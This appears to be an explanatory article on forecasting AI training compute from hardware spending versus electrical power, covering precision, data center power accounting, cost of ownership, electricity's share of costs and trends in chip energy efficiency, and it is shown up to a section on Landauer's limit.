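# Dollars versus watts in forecasts of AI training compute

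## How a forecast of AI compute is built

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers do to train an AI model, which means adjusting the numbers inside it, over weeks or months, until it performs its task well. Companies have raised the amount several-fold almost every year for more than a decade, and models trained with more of it have generally performed better. People who want to predict what AI systems will be able to do, or how much electricity data centers will need, therefore often start by forecasting training compute. To do that, they need a view on what limits it. Some forecasters project how much companies will spend on hardware and multiply by the computing that a dollar buys. Others start from electrical power and multiply by the computing that a watt supports. The choice makes little difference for machines that already exist, but it can change a forecast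 for 2030 several-fold.

### Counting operations

The basic unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Chip makers' datasheets list speed in FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step. Some software counts that step as one operation, but Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for the nonprofit research institute's public databases of AI models and hardware, counts it as two, as the datasheets do.

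Precision causes more trouble when counting FLOP. A computer stores each decimal number in a fixed number of bits, in AI work mostly 32, 16 or 8. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but simpler to multiply, so a chip usually does about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. The H100, a widely used AI chip from NVIDIA, runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and about double that in 8-bit, while drawing the same power. An 8-bit FLOP is a smaller piece of work than a 16-bit FLOP, so adding the two without converting them mixes different units.

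The number format can change which machines look comparable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku, which are close on a standard 64-bit test, at 5.6×10^17 and 4.4×10^17 FLOP/s. At 8 bits, Eagle is nearly seven times as fast because Fugaku has no chips built for low-precision arithmetic.

Between 2019 and 2025, AI developers moved training from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and partly to 8-bit. Epoch AI does not correct for this when it records a model's training compute, so some of the long-run growth in FLOP comes from the change of format. A forecaster who takes computing per dollar from a 16-bit figure and computing per watt from an 8-bit figure will get two forecasts that differ by a factor of about two because of the number formats alone.

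### Watts, watt-hours and what a site draws

Power, in watts, is the rate at which a machine draws electricity. Energy is the amount it draws over some period. A 1,000-watt heater, for example, uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh) in an hour. An average US household uses about 10,800 kWh a year, which averages 1.23 kilowatts over the year's 8,760 hours. Pilz and colleagues use that conversion to describe Colossus, a supercomputer owned by Elon Musk's company xAI and the fastest AI machine in their dataset in March 2025. It needs about 300 megawatts (MW, millions of watts), as much as 250,000 households.

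If Colossus ran at its peak power of 300 MW for 100 days, it would use 720 million kWh, about as much as 67,000 homes use in a year. Its actual use would be lower, because it wouldn't run at peak power the whole time. Pilz and colleagues found that supercomputers' peak power was 1.5 times their average power during a benchmark test, where both were recorded. Builders have to plan wires, transformers and cooling for the peak, while the electricity bill depends mostly on the kilowatt-hours used.

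A machine's energy efficiency is the number of FLOP/s it delivers per watt. A watt is one joule per second, so FLOP/s per watt equals FLOP per joule.

A power figure also depends on where it is measured. IT power is what the computing equipment draws, which includes the AI chips, ordinary processors, memory, storage and network switches. Facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. It can't fall below 1, and it averaged 1.14 for specialized AI data centers in the US in 2023.

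Colossus, for example, has 200,000 chips, which together draw 140 MW at the H100's rating of 700 watts each. Pilz and colleagues multiply by 2.03 for the rest of the computing equipment, which gives 284 MW of IT power, and then by a PUE of 1.10 for 2025, which gives about 313 MW of facility power, more than twice the chips' combined rating. Epoch AI's documentation uses smaller multipliers, 1.82 and 1.08, which give 275 MW for the same machine. Both sets of factors are reasonable, so a quoted power figure for a large site is uncertain by ten or fifteen percent.

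Companies do not always specify which kind of power they mean. According to OpenAI, its computing fleet grew from 0.2 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later, and then to 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats these figures as most likely IT power. This is a judgement, because OpenAI rents its capacity from several other companies.

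### What the dollars cover

A company pays capital costs once, for hardware and buildings, and running costs continually, for electricity, maintenance and staff. The dollar figures in this field are mostly capital costs, and often only part of them. Pilz and colleagues put the hardware cost of Colossus at $7 billion, which excludes the building, electricity and upkeep. They cite an outside estimate of $11.7 million per megawatt for data center construction. At Colossus's 300 MW, that would add about $3.5 billion, or 50%.

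A training run uses up only part of the hardware's life. If the owner writes off $7 billion of hardware evenly over four years, a 100-day run accounts for about $480 million of it, though the company needed the full $7 billion before the run could start. Either number can fairly be called the cost of the run, and they differ by a factor of almost fifteen. The dollar forecasts below use the purchase price. Total cost of ownership is a broader measure that spreads the purchase over the machine's life and adds the yearly running costs, so it is the one to use for calculating electricity's share of the cost.

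### Two formulas for one machine

Both kinds of forecast rely on a formula given in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, training compute = training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization. Utilization is the fraction of peak FLOP/s that a real run achieves. It is typically 30% to 50% for large runs, because chips wait for data from memory and for results from one another, and because few calculations split up perfectly.

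One of Epoch AI's worked examples is an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 2,500 chip-days on NVIDIA's V100. The V100 does 1.25×10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying that by 2,500 chip-days, 86,400 seconds per day and a utilization of 0.3 gives 8.1×10^21 FLOP.

To turn this into a forecast, a forecaster replaces the count of chips with a resource that somebody has to supply. The count of chips times their speed is the speed of the whole machine. One can write that speed as the money spent on the machine times its price-performance, which is FLOP/s per dollar of hardware:

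Training FLOP = dollars of hardware × FLOP/s per dollar × seconds of training × utilization

Or one can write it as the machine's power times its energy efficiency:

Training FLOP = watts × FLOP/s per watt × seconds of training × utilization

The watts here are peak watts because the datasheet speed is a peak speed. They must be the same kind in both places, either IT watts or facility watts.

Colossus runs at 2.0×10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which is 2.9×10^10 FLOP/s per dollar at $7 billion and 6.7×10^11 FLOP/s per watt at 300 MW. With these values, the dollar formula and the watt formula both give 6.9×10^26 FLOP for a 100-day run at a utilization of 0.4. For scale, Epoch AI lists xAI's language model Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. The Colossus figure generously assumes that one run gets the entire machine. Between 2019 and 2025, according to Pilz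 and colleagues, the largest company-owned machines were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required.

The dollar and watt calculations had to agree. FLOP/s per dollar is the machine's speed divided by its cost, so multiplying by the cost again returns the speed, and the same goes for watts. Errors in a past system's cost or power therefore don't change the result. Pilz and colleagues expect their hardware costs to be right only to within a factor of about three, but if Colossus really cost $14 billion, its price-performance was half as high and the total FLOP is unchanged. An error in cost does affect a forecast that takes a future budget from another source, such as a company's announced spending, and multiplies it by a price-performance figure based on the wrong cost.

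### How fast training compute grows, and from what

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their time by total FLOP, has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. At 5× a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months. Among the five largest models at any given time, it has grown about 10,000× since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, also gives about 5× a year for the most compute-intensive models, and notes that five more years at that pace would multiply training compute by roughly 3,000.

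Some published growth rates are lower, mostly because they cover other groups of models or other years. Epoch AI reports 4.4× a year since 2010 for notable models of every kind, many of them far from the frontier. Its May 2024 study found 4.2× a year for frontier models of all kinds after 2018. For the largest language models after mid-2020, when these had caught up with the rest of the frontier, it found 5×, with an interval of 3.1× to 7.3×. Including two outliers, both game-playing systems from Google DeepMind, lowered one fit for the years after 2018 to 3.3×.

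Many of the individual data points are uncertain because developers often do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI attaches an uncertainty of about 31× in either direction to its most speculative entries, including GPT-4. A trend that spans a factor of 10,000 can still be clear despite a good deal of such error, but the difference between a rate of 4.5 and 5 means little.

Epoch AI has also split the growth into its sources. Using data on 63 frontier models published since 2018, it fitted separate exponential trends to the number of chips, the length of the training run and the speed of each chip.

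| Source of growth | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | about 27% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. The three median growth rates multiply to about 3.6× a year, less than the 4.17× a year that Epoch AI measured directly for the same group. The gap arises because the missing data vary from model to model. For models with all three values recorded, the product grew 4.27× a year. Utilization may also have risen by about 1.1× a year, but only 22 models had usable figures. Among the five largest models at any given time, more chips account for nearly half of the growth.

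Training time enters the dollar and watt formulas in the same way. Since 2020, the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year. Epoch AI argues that this growth has to stop because hardware and algorithms keep improving, so a developer who commits to a very long run ends up worse off than one who waits and starts later with better tools. In its model, the longest sensible run is about nine months, which current trends would reach around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Developers could compensate by adding chips faster. If they don't, growth in training compute would slow from 5× a year to about 3.6×, and almost all of that would have to come from hardware.

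Dollars and watts are meant to explain the hardware part. More chips cost more money and draw more power, and better chips do more per dollar and per watt, but these relationships match the table only loosely. Pilz and colleagues found that speed per chip in the leading machines rose 1.6× a year while FLOP/s per watt rose only 1.34×, so power per chip rose too. Some of the table's increase in chip speed therefore comes from chips drawing more power.

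### Where the two formulas part

Growth rates multiply just as levels do. If spending doubles every year and FLOP/s per dollar rises 1.4× a year, computing speed grows 2.8× a year. For any past period, the growth rates of power and FLOP/s per watt must multiply to the same 2.8×. A forecaster has no such check on future growth, so she projects either spending or power and calculates the other from it.

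Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that price-performance improves 1.4× a year and energy efficiency 1.3×, starting from Colossus. One forecaster thinks that hardware budgets will double every year. Her forecast after four years is a $112 billion machine about 61 times as fast as Colossus, and its power draw, about 6.5 GW, follows from her assumptions about budget and hardware. Another thinks that the power available to one machine can grow only 1.5× a year. His forecast after four years is a 1.5 GW machine about 14 times as fast as Colossus, and its cost, about $26 billion, follows from his assumptions about power and hardware. Although they agree on the starting machine and on how hardware will improve, their forecasts of speed differ by a factor of more than four, and the gap widens every year.

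A forecaster has to choose whether to extrapolate spending or electrical power. The choice depends on which of the two will limit the size of the largest machines, and the answer may differ between next year and 2030. Power could matter in two ways. Electricity might become so expensive that it makes up a large part of the cost of computing, or it might stay cheap while companies cannot get enough of it at the sites and on the dates they want. Either would be a reason to forecast in watts, but the two call for different evidence and could lead to different forecasts.

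## Cost per FLOP and the share that electricity takes

Comparing electricity with the other costs of computing requires converting the chips' purchase price into a yearly cost. The chips account for most of the cost, and their price has been falling relative to their performance.

### How much computing a dollar buys

Price-performance, or FLOP/s per dollar of hardware, counts only the purchase price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts this measure for GPUs, the graphics chips most AI developers use, and leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. Price-performance can therefore improve without chips getting any cheaper to run.

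In Epoch AI's older series for leading data center chips, performance per dollar improved by about 37% a year. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, reported roughly 30% from an earlier edition of the series. Epoch AI's newer estimate is 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Over five years, computing per dollar grows by a factor of 4.8 at 37% a year and 7.3 at 49%, so the choice of rate matters when forecasting compute from a budget.

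The two rates differ partly because they measure different things. For the older series, Epoch AI took the price of a complete NVIDIA server when its chip came out, corrected it for inflation, and divided it by the eight GPUs inside, so each chip's price includes a share of the rest of the server. The newer series uses the price of the chip or module alone. It divides the total performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by the dollars buyers spent on them, so chips that sell in larger numbers count for more.

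The newer series also measures performance in bit-operations per second, which is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. The H100's 16-bit and 8-bit speeds both come to about 1.6×10^16 bit-operations per second. This measure removes most of the problem of mixing number formats.

Growth in the newer series is uneven because the series is weighted by spending. Price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while buyers were mostly ordering the H100. It then roughly doubled each year as they moved to NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Three years with one changeover is a short period from which to estimate a trend. Growth from the first quarter to the last, from 5.6×10^11 to 1.4×10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, works out to about 40% a year.

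Epoch AI also compares two chips over a longer period. In constant dollars, the GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times what NVIDIA's P100 cost at its launch in 2016, and it is about 200 times as fast in bit-operations, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. That is an improvement of 49% a year over nine years, the same as the rate since 2023. So the gap between Epoch AI's two rates probably comes more from differences in what they include than from faster progress in recent years.

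An independent estimate falls in between. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) fitted trends to NVIDIA's data center chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Performance per dollar grew 40.8% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 31.3% in 32-bit, even though release prices rose 14.8% a year.

Some of the variation in these figures comes from how chips are priced, not from better chips. Epoch AI prices the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so the same chip's performance per dollar rose. Google's TPU v6e, which Google designs for its own data centers, offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300. But Epoch AI counts the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes NVIDIA's profit.

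### From a purchase price to a yearly cost

Annual total cost of ownership includes a share of the purchase price. If a $1 million server lasts five years, writing it off evenly gives $200,000 a year.

This is too low, because the $1 million could have earned a return somewhere else. The discount rate is the yearly return that the company's lenders and shareholders expect on their money. With a discount rate of r and a lifetime of n years, the yearly cost of a purchase is its price multiplied by the capital recovery factor:

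Capital recovery factor = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

At 7% over five years the factor is 0.244, so the server costs $244,000 a year. This equals the yearly payment on a five-year loan for the server's price. In the first year, $70,000 of the payment is interest and the remaining $174,000 repays part of the loan, which leaves $826,000 outstanding. Interest in the second year is then only $58,000, so more of the payment goes to repaying the loan, and the fifth payment clears it.

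For equipment that lasts a few years, the annual capital cost depends more on lifetime than on the discount rate. At a 7% discount rate, it is 38% of the purchase price for a three-year life and 19% for a seven-year life. The total annual cost also includes running costs, mainly electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes.

### The yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data center

In 2026 Epoch AI modelled a typical data center with 1 GW of IT power, owned by a large US cloud company. Every server in it is a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Epoch AI uses a capital recovery factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the building, which lasts much longer. The total cost is $8.5 million a year per megawatt of IT power, or $8.5 billion a year for the site.

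The electricity bill needs four inputs:

- The IT equipment can draw 1 GW.
- On average it draws 71% of that. Epoch AI calls this the utilization rate, but it describes power and is separate from the utilization in the training-compute formula.
- The PUE is 1.14, so cooling and losses add 14%.
- Electricity costs 8.34 cents per kWh. This is an average of 2024 industrial prices in US states, weighted by the number of data center projects in each.

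Multiplying 1 GW by 1.14, 0.71 and the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 7.1 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 7.1 billion kWh. At 8.34 cents per kWh, that comes to $0.59 billion, about 7% of the yearly cost.

Electricity's share does not change much when the inputs change. The table's totals for other server lifetimes come from Epoch AI, and the remaining figures are calculated from its inputs.

| Case | Total cost per year | Electricity per year | Electricity's share |
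|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $8.5 billion | $0.59 billion | 7% |
| IT equipment lasts 3 years | $13 billion | $0.59 billion | 5% |
| IT equipment lasts 7 years | $7 billion | $0.59 billion | 8% |
| IT equipment draws full power all year | $8.7 billion | $0.83 billion | 10% |
| Power price doubles | $9.1 billion | $1.18 billion | 13% |

Total cost depends far more on how long the servers last than on the price of power. Shortening their life from seven years to three adds $6 billion a year, ten times the electricity bill. Doubling the power price adds 7%, so a developer with a fixed budget would get about 7% less computing. That is about two weeks of growth when training compute grows 5× a year.

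Epoch AI describes this as a stylized model and lists several reasons why a real site would differ. One reason especially relevant to electricity is that the modeled site takes all its power from the grid. Generating power onsite would probably raise the facility's cost.

*The economics behind data center growth* (2025), by energy consultants at CRA, similarly suggests that the cost of generating capacity may be a relatively small factor for data centers, though people in the energy business tend to treat it as a key consideration. It puts the capital cost of a large data center at roughly $12 million per MW.

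### The cost of an H100 hour

In the 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, head of the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the full cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years. His figure includes the chip, server, networking, data center, staff, spare parts and the cost of credit. He says doubling the price of power would raise it to $1.50 an hour.

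That implies about 10 cents of electricity per hour, or 7% of the cost. Epoch AI's inputs give a similar figure. An H100 and its share of the other computing equipment draw about 1.42 kW at peak. With a PUE of 1.14, an average draw of 71% of peak, and a price of 8.34 cents per kWh, the electricity costs 9.6 cents an hour.

An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak does 1.44×10^18 FLOP in an hour, so 10^18 FLOP costs about 97 cents. At that rate, a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, would cost around $490 million, including about $35 million for electricity. If the price of power doubled, the developer would pay another $35 million.

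Patel mentions AI companies signing two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour. Electricity is about 4% of that price, and doubling the power price would cut the owner's margin from $1 an hour to 90 cents.

### Whether electricity's share is rising

The idea that electricity will overtake hardware as the main cost of computing goes back to at least 2005, and a single year's 7% can't settle it. The useful thing to know is what makes the share go up or down. For each kilowatt of IT power, let E be the yearly electricity bill and K all the other yearly costs. Then:

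Electricity's share = E / (E + K) = 1 / (1 + K/E)

E = power price × PUE × average draw × 8,760 hours

In Epoch AI's model, electricity (E) costs about $590 and everything else (K) costs about $7,900, so K/E is 13.4. Electricity's share of the total depends only on this ratio and reaches one half when K equals E. That would require the other costs to fall about 13-fold at a fixed power price, or the power price to rise to about $1.12 per kWh with the other costs fixed.

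Most of K is hardware, and the hardware cost per watt is FLOP/s per watt divided by FLOP/s per dollar. If the power price, PUE, average draw and lifetime stay the same, electricity's share of hardware and power costs rises when price-performance improves faster than energy efficiency, and falls when it improves more slowly. For example, if a new chip does twice as much work at the same power and costs twice as much, its price-performance is unchanged but its energy efficiency has doubled. Its electricity bill is therefore half as large relative to the hardware cost.

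The growth rates quoted above give some reason to expect electricity's share to rise. Price-performance has risen 1.49× a year since 2023, while the FLOP/s per watt of the leading machines rose only 1.34× a year between 2019 and 2025. The ratio of these rates suggests that K/E falls by about 10% a year. Even at that rate, electricity would take about 24 years to reach half of the cost, if buildings and all the other items became cheaper at the same pace as the hardware.

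The comparison is also shaky because it sets recent chip prices against the efficiency of whole machines over a different period. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured both trends on one set of chips and found the opposite. Release prices of NVIDIA's data center chips rose 14.8% a year and their rated power only 4.6%, so the chip price per watt of rated power rose about 10% a year. Among each year's top chips, it rose about 13% a year. Unless electricity prices rose just as fast, electricity became a smaller part of the cost of owning these chips. Many chips in the dataset sit on cards that can draw at most about 300 watts, though, which held down the growth in power.

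Epoch AI's earlier model, which used 2024's H100 servers, gave a cost of $10.8 million per MW per year, compared with $8.5 million in its newer model with the GB200. If the electricity bill were the same in both, electricity's share of the cost would have risen from 5.5% to 7%. Some of the drop in cost comes from updated inputs and from modelling a larger site, so the comparison is weak evidence about the hardware itself.

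In an older paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of the final training run for frontier models published between late 2015 and the end of 2023. On average, AI chips made up 44% of the hardware and energy cost, the rest of the server 29%, the network connecting the servers 17%, and electricity 9%. For four models they also estimated the whole development cost, including experiments and research staff, and electricity made up 2% to 6% of that total.

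Cottier and colleagues' 9% is higher than Epoch AI's 7% largely because it excludes the data center building. At CRA's $12 million per MW and a capital recovery factor of 0.13, a building costs about $1.6 million a year per MW. Subtracting that from Epoch AI's $8.5 million raises electricity's share to 8.5%, close to the 9%.

The two calculations also write off hardware at different speeds. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year because better ones come out, and their formula charges a run at a yearly rate of 32% of the hardware's value, compared with 24% in Epoch AI's calculation. At Epoch AI's slower rate, the 9% electricity share that Cottier and colleagues found would be about 12%. On a like-for-like basis, electricity's share has been roughly flat or has fallen a little since those models. Cottier and colleagues added that power could still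 be hard to get despite its small share of the cost, since regulation and logistics could hold up supply.

### What chip makers' margins do to the share

Elsewhere in the same interview, Patel gives a higher share for energy, 10–15% of the cost, and thinks it could reach 30% if AI companies move to custom chips and NVIDIA's margins are no longer above 70%. This range doesn't fit well with his H100 example. If electricity were 10–15% of $1.40, doubling the power price would add 14 to 21 cents an hour, not the 10 he gives. Both use round numbers from a conversation, and either could be slightly off.

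His point about margins holds whichever starting figure is right. At a 70% gross margin, the seller has $70 left from every $100 a buyer spends on chips after covering production costs. The buyer's electricity bill includes no comparable margin. If the chip and the power price stay the same, a smaller margin makes the hardware cheaper but leaves the electricity bill unchanged, so electricity's share of the cost rises.

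In Epoch AI's model, annual costs per MW are about $1.6 million for the building, $0.6 million for electricity and $6.3 million for everything else, nearly all of it servers and networking. If that $6.3 million were all spent on equipment sold at a 70% margin, and the margin vanished, it would fall to $1.9 million and electricity's share of the total would rise from 7% to about 15%. This is an upper bound, because some of the $6.3 million goes to maintenance and taxes, and many of the parts come from suppliers with lower margins. The same calculation raises Patel's 10–15% to 20–29%, so his 30% is about the most that lower margins could produce.

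Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and pay their manufacturing partners a margin that is typically lower than NVIDIA's. If Google's chips are about as energy-efficient as NVIDIA's, electricity makes up a larger share of Google's computing costs than of the costs of a company that buys GPUs. This would affect how Google designs its chips, because saving a watt is worth more relative to the price of the hardware when the hardware is cheaper.

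Margins can also distort a forecast made in dollars. If NVIDIA halved its prices, price-performance would double, and a forecast that assumed a fixed hardware budget would show twice as much compute. Each chip would still need the same amount of power.

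## Energy per FLOP and how fast it falls

A forecast in watts measures hardware progress by energy efficiency instead of price-performance. Energy per FLOP is the inverse of energy efficiency. AI data centers built around 2025 use roughly one picojoule (pJ), a trillionth of a joule, per FLOP.

### From the chip to the site

Energy efficiency depends on whether the watts cover the chip, the server around it or the whole site. Epoch AI used the specifications of NVIDIA's GB200 systems to estimate how much power each layer adds. At peak operation, a server draws 1.53 watts for every watt its GPUs draw. Switches and management computers outside the servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and losses multiply it by another 1.4. The whole site therefore draws 2.44 watts for every GPU watt, so GPUs take about 40% of its power.

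Each GPU in a GB200 has a rating of 1,200 watts and does about 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Applying Epoch AI's multipliers gives:

| Level | Watts per GPU | FLOP/s per watt | Energy per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU alone | 1,200 | 2.1×10^12 | 0.48 pJ |
| Server | 1,840 | 1.4×10^12 | 0.73 pJ |
| All IT equipment | 2,090 | 1.2×10^12 | 0.84 pJ |
| Whole site | 2,930 | 8.5×10^11 | 1.17 pJ |

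A site with 1 GW of facility power could therefore run about 340,000 of these GPUs, while the chip rating alone would suggest 830,000.

The factor of 1.4 is a PUE, much higher than the 1.14 in the electricity bill above. The 1.14 is a yearly average, while Epoch AI's 1.4 is for a site at full load and is the average of two estimates, 1.44 and 1.35. Builders plan for peak load, so 1.4 is the right figure for working out how many chips a site can power. That figure is uncertain, though. NVIDIA claims a PUE of around 1.25 for its Blackwell systems, which would raise the site's efficiency by 12%.

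### Where the gains come from

Chip designers have lowered energy per FLOP in several ways, and some of them can't go on for much longer.

Smaller transistors were the main source for decades. A transistor is an electronic switch, and a smaller one takes less energy to flip. The wires between transistors have not improved as much. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, write the energy that a chip spends on charging wires as:

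Wire energy per FLOP = capacitance per length × wire length × number of wires charged × voltage²

Capacitance, the charge a wire takes up per volt, stayed about the same per centimeter of wire from 2007 to 2022. Wires get shorter when transistors shrink, but the industry's 2022 roadmap has the spacing between transistor gates falling only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037, and voltage falling from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts. With those figures, the formula gives a 1.7× improvement over 15 years. A trend of 1.34× a year would give about 80× over the same period.

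Lower precision has also helped, since the circuit for multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) argues that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025, when common formats had shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so there is little room to reduce precision further.

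Specialized circuits remove overhead. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors, or about 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle. Ho and colleagues estimate that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the H100's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still about ten times the minimum. AI chips reduce the overhead by having one control unit direct many multipliers, which makes them good at fewer kinds of work. Further specialization could yield perhaps another factor of ten, but that gain can't be repeated.

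Moving data is the largest remaining use of energy. Ho and colleagues list about 0.15 pJ for a 16-bit operation and about 5 pJ for reading a single bit from ordinary memory, so fetching a 16-bit number takes around 500 times as much energy as using it. Designers reduce this energy by putting memory closer to the processor and by arranging multipliers in grids that pass numbers along, so the chip fetches each number once and uses it many times. Better packaging could keep reducing the energy spent moving data over several generations of chips.

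Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) report in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* that 16-bit speed per chip rose about 50-fold between 2017 and 2025, while the rate at which a chip can read its memory rose about 10-fold. Ironwood can therefore read only about a fifth as much data per operation as TPU v2 could. This partly explains its higher rated efficiency, but programs have to reuse data more heavily to get the benefit.

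### The measured trend

Pilz and colleagues measured the efficiency of whole sites. From their dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers, they took the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. They divided each machine's peak 16-bit speed by its peak facility power, using the owner's power figure when available and an estimate otherwise. In the fitted trend, efficiency grows 1.34× a year, the rate quoted above (90% interval 1.25× to 1.43×), and so doubles every 2.4 years.

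Almost all of the improvement came from new chips, and efficiency jumped with each new generation. Better cooling and power conversion added less than 5% a year. Pilz and colleagues assumed a fixed ratio between the power of the chips and that of the other computing equipment, so their estimates would miss any savings in switches or ordinary processors. Because they used 16-bit speeds throughout, the 1.34× figure leaves out the gain from moving to 8-bit training.

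Comparing the fastest machines at the start and end of the period gives a lower rate of improvement. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the fastest in January 2019. It had 27,648 V100 chips and drew 13 MW, which works out to about 2.7×10^11 FLOP/s per watt. Six years later, Colossus reached 6.7×10^11, 2.5 times Summit's efficiency, an improvement of only 1.16× a year. A fit to 57 machines is better evidence than a comparison of two, but the difference is a reason not to read the trend too precisely.

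Most estimates put the efficiency gain for chips alone between 1.25× and 1.4× a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the highest of these. In its 2026 overview, Epoch AI repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to 29% a year. It also states there that NVIDIA's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020, which is a gain of 32% a year. In an older study, Epoch AI found that the efficiency of GPUs used for machine learning doubled every 3.0 years, or 26% a year.

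Jouppi and colleagues report that Google's Ironwood chip has 29.3 times the peak performance per rated watt of TPU v2, from eight years earlier. A factor of two comes from counting Ironwood's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, the gain is about 14.7×, or 1.40× a year. Progress was very uneven, with efficiency barely changing between the 2021 and 2023 chips.

The newest chips in volume production are NVIDIA's Rubin generation. The only like-for-like comparison is secondhand. *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a blog post by gu-log, reports SemiAnalysis figures for 8-bit speed per watt, which rose about 47% from Hopper, the H100's generation, to Blackwell, and about 83% from Blackwell to Rubin. The combined gain is 2.7× between 2022 and 2026, or 1.28× a year, which is close to the older trend.

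Even the 83% depends on which power rating one uses. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives Rubin's as 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, and at the same speed a chip is 22% less efficient at 2.3 kilowatts than at 1.8. Sharma concludes that Rubin's rated FLOP per joule are not clearly better than Blackwell's, but his Blackwell figures look wrong because the 8-bit figure is five times the 16-bit one, when it should be about double.

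NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* advertises a far larger gain for Rubin, up to 10 times the inference throughput per megawatt. Inference throughput is the amount of output a finished model produces. Faster memory and better links can raise it without adding any FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows the same kind of gap across the world's stock of chips, where capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. A forecast of training FLOP should therefore use FLOP per joule rather than throughput claims, though throughput may be closer to what customers care about.

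### Rated power and real power

Chip and server power ratings are maximums. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) compared an eight-H100 server's 10.2-kilowatt rating with the power such servers drew during training. They used measurements from one server at Brookhaven National Laboratory and published data from a cloud company's training runs, some of which used several servers. Even the heaviest workloads averaged no more than 76% of the rating, or about 7.8 kilowatts.

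Many published estimates of training energy multiply rated power by running time. Newkirk and colleagues found that this method was off by 27% to 37%. A statistical model based on the number of operations per server had an average error of about 11%. The tests used benchmark runs, which are much smaller than frontier training runs. Chips in frontier runs spend more time communicating, and their average power draw could be different.

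A server's fans, memory and links stay on while its chips wait for data, so it uses some electricity without doing arithmetic. An eight-GPU H100 server has a peak speed of about 8×10^15 FLOP/s, and dividing its rated power by that speed gives 1.3 pJ per FLOP. If the server draws 76% of its rated power and achieves 40% of its peak speed, each FLOP it performs takes 2.4 pJ, almost twice as much.

Failures also waste energy. Goodput is the share of a system's normal training speed that remains after time lost to errors and recovery. Jouppi and colleagues report a goodput of 93% for Google's Gemini 2.5, trained across several groups of 8,960 chips, and 97% by a similar measure for the smaller-scale training of Gemini 1.0. They favour judging chips by average power per unit of goodput. They also write that performance per watt now ranks above performance per total cost of ownership, because power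 for new data centers is hard to get.

The watt formula accounts for unused FLOP through its utilization term, but it assumes that equipment draws its full rated power. Where power supply is the limit, an operator who planned around the measured 76% of rated power could fit up to 30% more servers on the same connection. The operator would need to cap peaks in power draw, since Newkirk and colleagues saw the draw fluctuate during the training of transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. The 1.34× growth rate still holds as long as utilization and the ratio of real to rated power stay about the same.

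### How far conventional chips can go

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for irreversible computing. Erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 2.9×10^-21 joules. All current chips use far more energy per FLOP, partly because one FLOP involves many switches and partly because a switch needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum energy to hold its state reliably.

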